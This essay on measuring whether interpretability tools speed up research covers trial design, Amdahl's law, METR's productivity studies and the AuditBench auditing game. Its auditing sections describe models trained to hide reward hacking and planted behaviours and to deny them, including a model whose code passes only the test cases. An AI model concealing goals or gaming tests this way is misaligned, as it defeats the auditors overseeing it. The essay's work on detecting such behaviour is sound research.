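If somebody leaves the study after seven hours because they changed jobs, the evaluator knows only that they had not found the answer by then. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients still alive when a trial ends, can use those seven hours without inventing a finishing time. It assumes that people who leave would have done about as well as those who stay, which is reasonable for a job change but not for somebody who quits because the tool isn't helping. The evaluator should count that person as unsuccessful for the full 20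 hours.

### How many people a comparison needs

Several of the evaluations of model-inspection tools had only three participants. Suppose an evaluator gives three experts tool A and three others tool B, and they report an average of 10 and 13 insights. The counts within each group have a standard deviation of 5, which means that people typically differ from their group's average by about that much. The uncertainty in the difference between the averages, its standard error, is

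5 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 4.1

For a 95% confidence interval with so few people, the evaluator multiplies the standard error by 2.78 to get 11.3. The difference is therefore 3 ± 11.3, or about −8 to 14. Tool B might produce more than twice as many insights as tool A, or far fewer.

The evaluator can also work out how many people would be enough. Studies often aim for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference if it really exists. For a difference of 3, the number of people in each group is about

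2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5² / 3² ≈ 44

Here 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The study needs 88 people in total, and few toolmakers can find that many interpretability researchers. A study in which everyone used both tools would need fewer people, because each person would serve as their own comparison. But someone who has explored a model with one tool already knows what is in it when they try the other.

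The number of participants required depends on the size of the effect. With three people per tool, the evaluator could reliably detect only a difference of about 15 insights or more, which is larger than either group's average. Very small studies can reveal an enormous improvement, but a 20% increase in research speed, which would still be valuable, would almost certainly go undetected.

### When inspection is a small part of the project

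A large speed-up in inspection can still have little effect on the whole project. If inspection takes up 20% of a project and a tool halves it, the project shrinks to 80% + 10% = 90% of its original length. The speed-up is 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11. Even a tool that made inspection instantaneous would give only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. Computer scientists know this rule as Amdahl's law. If p is the share of the time that inspection takes and s is the speed-up in inspection,

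speed-up of the whole project = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the heart-failure project that Mirel and Görg followed, visualization tools were central to stages that took 13% of its weeks. If better tools had eliminated those stages and changed nothing else, the project would have gone about 1.15 times as fast.

The formula assumes that the rest of the work takes the same amount of time, which may be wrong. A browser that leads researchers to better features could shorten the later stages, while one that produces plausible guesses faster than researchers can test them could lengthen those stages.

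Scientists who use AI report something like the second problem. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed more than 600 scientists. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, to stages such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted unusually keen AI users. It also had no comparison group of scientists without AI, so it cannot show how much of the backlog AI caused.

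The bottleneck may be less severe in interpretability than in biology, because researchers can test many ideas about a model on a computer without waiting for laboratory work. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system in which an AI agent investigates why a language model did something unexpected. The agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs. A complete investigation costs about $1–2. Somebody still has to decide which results matter, and editing prompts reveals little about the model's internals.

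The same arithmetic applies to AI companies' own research. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, estimated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that the newer code was as good and as concise as the old. The estimated gain is far less than eightfold because coding is only part of the job. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

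### Felt and measured speed

In a survey by Codreanu and colleagues, scientists said that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. They had to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI, and they may have forgotten the extra work that AI creates. Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking AI outputs. Someone who saves seven hours before checking and spends a quarter of them on checks keeps just over five.

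METR tested estimates like these in a randomized trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developers could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took an average of two hours each, and recorded the time they spent, including time on any corrections that reviewers asked for.

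Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI, a speed-up factor of about 0.84. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had also predicted a reduction, with economists estimating 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers' predictions for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They could tell a long task from a short one, but they misjudged how AI affected the time they took. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work, though Becker and colleagues found only unclear evidence that developers were trading speed for ease.

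The size of the slowdown is uncertain. Becker and colleagues' 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 39% increase in time. Lijo reanalysed the data with a method suited to small numbers of participants and got an interval that just includes zero. Comparing average hours instead of using METR's regression on the logarithm of time raised the estimated slowdown to 24%. The finding about self-reports depends less on the method, because none of these intervals includes the 20% time saving the developers thought they had made.

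METR's result applies to the AI tools of early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and to experts working on large projects they knew very well. Becker and colleagues warned against extending it to other settings or later models. METR began repeating the experiment in August 2025 and has reported on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval | Speed-up |
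|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Ten who returned for the second study | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 newly recruited | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

METR considers the second set of results unreliable and probably too low. By then, many developers did not want to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants admitted they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting anything that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. Another finished none of the tasks assigned by coin flip to be done without AI. People who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

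An evaluator of a popular interpretability tool would face the same difficulty. Once researchers depend on a feature browser, those who benefit most will be the least willing to give it up for an experiment, so the best time for a randomized trial is before everybody has the tool.

METR's percentages should not be applied to feature browsers, because a coding assistant writes part of the final product, whereas a browser displays evidence that a person still has to interpret. The developers also knew what each task was before they started, and reviewers decided whether the result was good enough. Researchers exploring a model may not know what they are looking for, and may have nobody to confirm that they have found it. The gap between felt and measured speed is more likely to carry over, because researchers using a browser also have to imagine how long the same work would have taken without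 it. Saraiya and colleagues found that seeing more charts of gene data made people feel they were learning when they had stopped reporting new insights.

### Asking experts to rate the tool

Evaluators who cannot run a trial can ask visualization experts to judge a tool. In *Value-Driven Evaluation of Visualizations* (2014), Stasko argued that a visualization's value is the sum of the time it saves in answering questions, the insights it leads to, how well it conveys the essence of the data, and the confidence it gives people. Stasko described this sum as a qualitative guide and did not say how to measure its parts.

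Wall, Agnihotri and colleagues (2018), in *A Heuristic Approach to Value-Driven Evaluation of Visualizations*, turned it into a questionnaire called ICE-T, for insight, confidence, essence and time. Experts try the tool and rate 21 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One statement about insight is "The visualization helps generate data-driven questions". The evaluator averages the ratings of related statements to score each guideline, then averages the guideline scores to score each of the four components, and the component scores to get an overall score. Wall and colleagues suggest a good visualization should score at least 5 overall, and that a score of 4 or less is a reason to consider a redesign.

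Wall and colleagues tested ICE-T on three student projects that displayed the same data about American colleges. Fifteen experts, all with doctorates, gave the projects average scores of 5.30, 4.67 and 3.96, ranking them in the same order as the course instructors' grades. The researchers estimated from how closely the raters agreed that five would be enough. Several raters were sceptical of the method, partly because a display that suits one task may be poor for another.

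ICE-T is quick and could help a toolmaker find weaknesses before recruiting any users. But its time component is based on the experts' ratings of design features that ought to make people faster, such as whether the display "shows key characteristics of the data at a glance", not on measured time. A feature browser could score 7 on that statement while showing misleading examples. The experts might notice, since the confidence component covers misleading displays, but only if they know enough about the model to recognise the problem.

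The total also depends on how Wall and colleagues grouped the statements. The single statement about missing or faulty data makes up a whole guideline, so it counts for a twelfth of the total, while each of the three statements about whether the display helps people answer questions counts for a thirty-sixth. Wall and colleagues acknowledge this and say that evaluators can choose other weights. They leave to future work whether a high insight score predicts that users will report more insights.

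### Searching for a planted objective

Auditing games come closer to measuring discovery. The organisers train a hidden behaviour into a language model, and investigators try to find it without knowing what it is, much as teams in the VAST contest searched for planted threats.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier game in which Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue and conceal a reward-hacking objective, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. Three of four human teams found the objective using auditing tools. This is much better evidence than a list of insights, because the teams had to reach a specific and correct conclusion. But four teams are too few to estimate how much any particular tool contributed. One more failure would have cut the success rate from 75% to 50%. The organisers also cannot reuse participants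 who already know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues used AI agents as investigators to get around the shortage of people. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour.

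The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it named up to ten possible behaviours and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate |
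|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that supplies the first words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

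The best tools did not look inside the target model. The five that read or changed its internal activity helped in some cases. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, agents did slightly worse with these tools than without them.

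Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average but helped a lot with one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of the model, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight of 16 with the autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government. A toolmaker could publish this example alone as an impressive case study. Other tools did even better on the same model, succeeding in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

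Agents often failed even when a tool gave them good evidence. One target model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The autoencoder showed the agent features about the input and output of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Agents also neglected useful tools. They never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper model. Sheshadri and colleagues call these failures the tool-to-agent gap. An evaluator who checked only whether a tool's output contained a relevant clue would miss this gap.

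AuditBench measures how many investigations succeed within a fixed budget, so it does not directly measure how much a tool speeds up discovery. Running the agents with several budgets would show how much extra work an agent without the tool needs to reach the same success rate. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because a researcher who received one correct idea and nine false ones would still have to test them, and that time should count toward the total time to discovery.

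AI agents are convenient participants because they can repeat a search without remembering the answer. Their results are more relevant to tools for agents than to tools for people. In AuditBench, the agents received a tool's output as text, so the results cannot show whether a person would understand a display or notice an odd feature on a crowded screen. A stronger agent might also use the tools better than Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

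### Planted and natural behaviour

An auditing game is useful evidence about real research only if finding a planted behaviour resembles finding one that arose on its own. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the two may differ, because they trained in each behaviour deliberately and separately. Earlier work by Minder and colleagues suggests that such training changes a small, easily readable part of a model's internal activity. A behaviour that emerges gradually from ordinary training may be more spread out and harder to find.

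The agents' success also depends heavily on how researchers plant a behaviour. Averaged across tools, the agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model in AuditBench and 22.2% on the hardest, although the behaviours were the same. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise argues that interpretability results from models with planted behaviours ("model organisms") depend strongly on the training method. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking whether such a model's internal activity looks natural before using it as a test. Until such checks are common, researchers cannot assume that a tool that does best on one kind of planted model will do best on others.

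Karvonen and colleagues tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. They collected unexpected responses that language models gave to ordinary users' prompts, and ran experiments to find out what changed those responses. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

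The researchers then showed a second AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations, including sparse autoencoders. All three kinds of tool had helped investigators in earlier auditing games, but none improved the predictions. This was true for both models that Karvonen and colleagues examined and for predictor agents from three companies.

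The tools' outputs often mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but almost never stated the causal link. For one tool, an AI judge found an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

The result is a serious warning about relying on planted behaviours, but the two kinds of test also differ in other ways. In an auditing game, the investigator has to discover what is wrong. Karvonen and colleagues' agents already knew the behaviour and had to predict what would change it, which they could often do from the conversation alone. They were not allowed to experiment on the model, because that would have revealed the answer. A tool that doesn't improve these predictions might still help an investigator decide where to look.

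### A trial with staggered access

A good trial would use both planted behaviours, since their answers are known, and open problems, for realism. Suppose an evaluator recruits 24 researchers who study language models with notebooks and scripts and have not yet used a new feature browser. The evaluator randomly divides them into three groups of eight, keeping colleagues together so that those with the browser don't share its results with those still waiting for it.

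| Group | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–12 | Weeks 13–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Notebook | Browser | Browser | Browser |
| B | Notebook | Notebook | Browser | Browser |
| C | Notebook | Notebook | Notebook | Browser |

The most useful comparisons come from weeks 5–12, when some people have the browser and others don't. Everyone may get faster over the four months as they gain experience or as better AI assistants come out, and comparing people in the same weeks avoids attributing that speedup to the browser. Weeks 13–16 show whether group A, with two months of practice, works faster than group C, which is new to the browser.

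Everyone gets the browser eventually and nobody has to give it up, which should reduce the refusals that spoiled METR's second study. The evaluator should analyze people in their assigned groups even if they go back to the notebook. Otherwise, the browser's results would come only from people who liked it.

In each four-week block, every researcher investigates two models with planted behaviours, spending up to ten hours on each. The evaluator plants the behaviours using several training methods and randomly assigns models to researchers so that each model is investigated both with and without the browser. Researchers may submit up to three answers per model, and time spent after a wrong answer still counts. A few models have no planted behaviour, so the evaluator can measure how often researchers report one anyway.

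This part of the trial produces 192 timed searches, but it can detect only a fairly large effect. If times vary as much as they did in METR's first trial, comparisons within weeks 5–12 would have 80% power to detect about a 1.5-fold speed-up. Detecting a 1.2-fold speed-up would take about 100 researchers. Comparing each person's times before and after they get the browser would add some information, but similarities between colleagues would reduce the total. The evaluator could also run AI agents on the same models hundreds of times, with and without the browser's data, but should report the agents' results separately from the researchers'.

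For the rest of the time, the researchers work on their own problems. They log the hours they spend on inspection, testing and other work, so the evaluator can calculate how much a faster search would shorten a whole project. When they think they have found something, they write down the claim, the date and a prediction that could prove it wrong.

Independent checkers then test each claim by checking it against new text and by changing the model's internal activity. The evaluator removes screenshots and anything else that would reveal which tool the researcher used, because checkers who trust a tool may look less carefully. Lijo found this with AI reviewers that were checking financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. The reviewers let no errors through when Lijo told them the true error rate, but when told it was 3%, they checked far less, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained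 a wrong figure.

Open-ended discoveries often have no clear starting time, so the evaluator compares the number of verified findings per month of work. Over the 16 weeks, the three groups together spend 48 researcher-months with the browser and 48 without, counting each four-week block as a month. If they confirm 12 findings with it and 8 without, the rate is 1.5 times as high with the browser. But with so few findings, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.6 to 3.7, so the evaluator would need several such trials, or a much longer one, to learn whether the browser helps.
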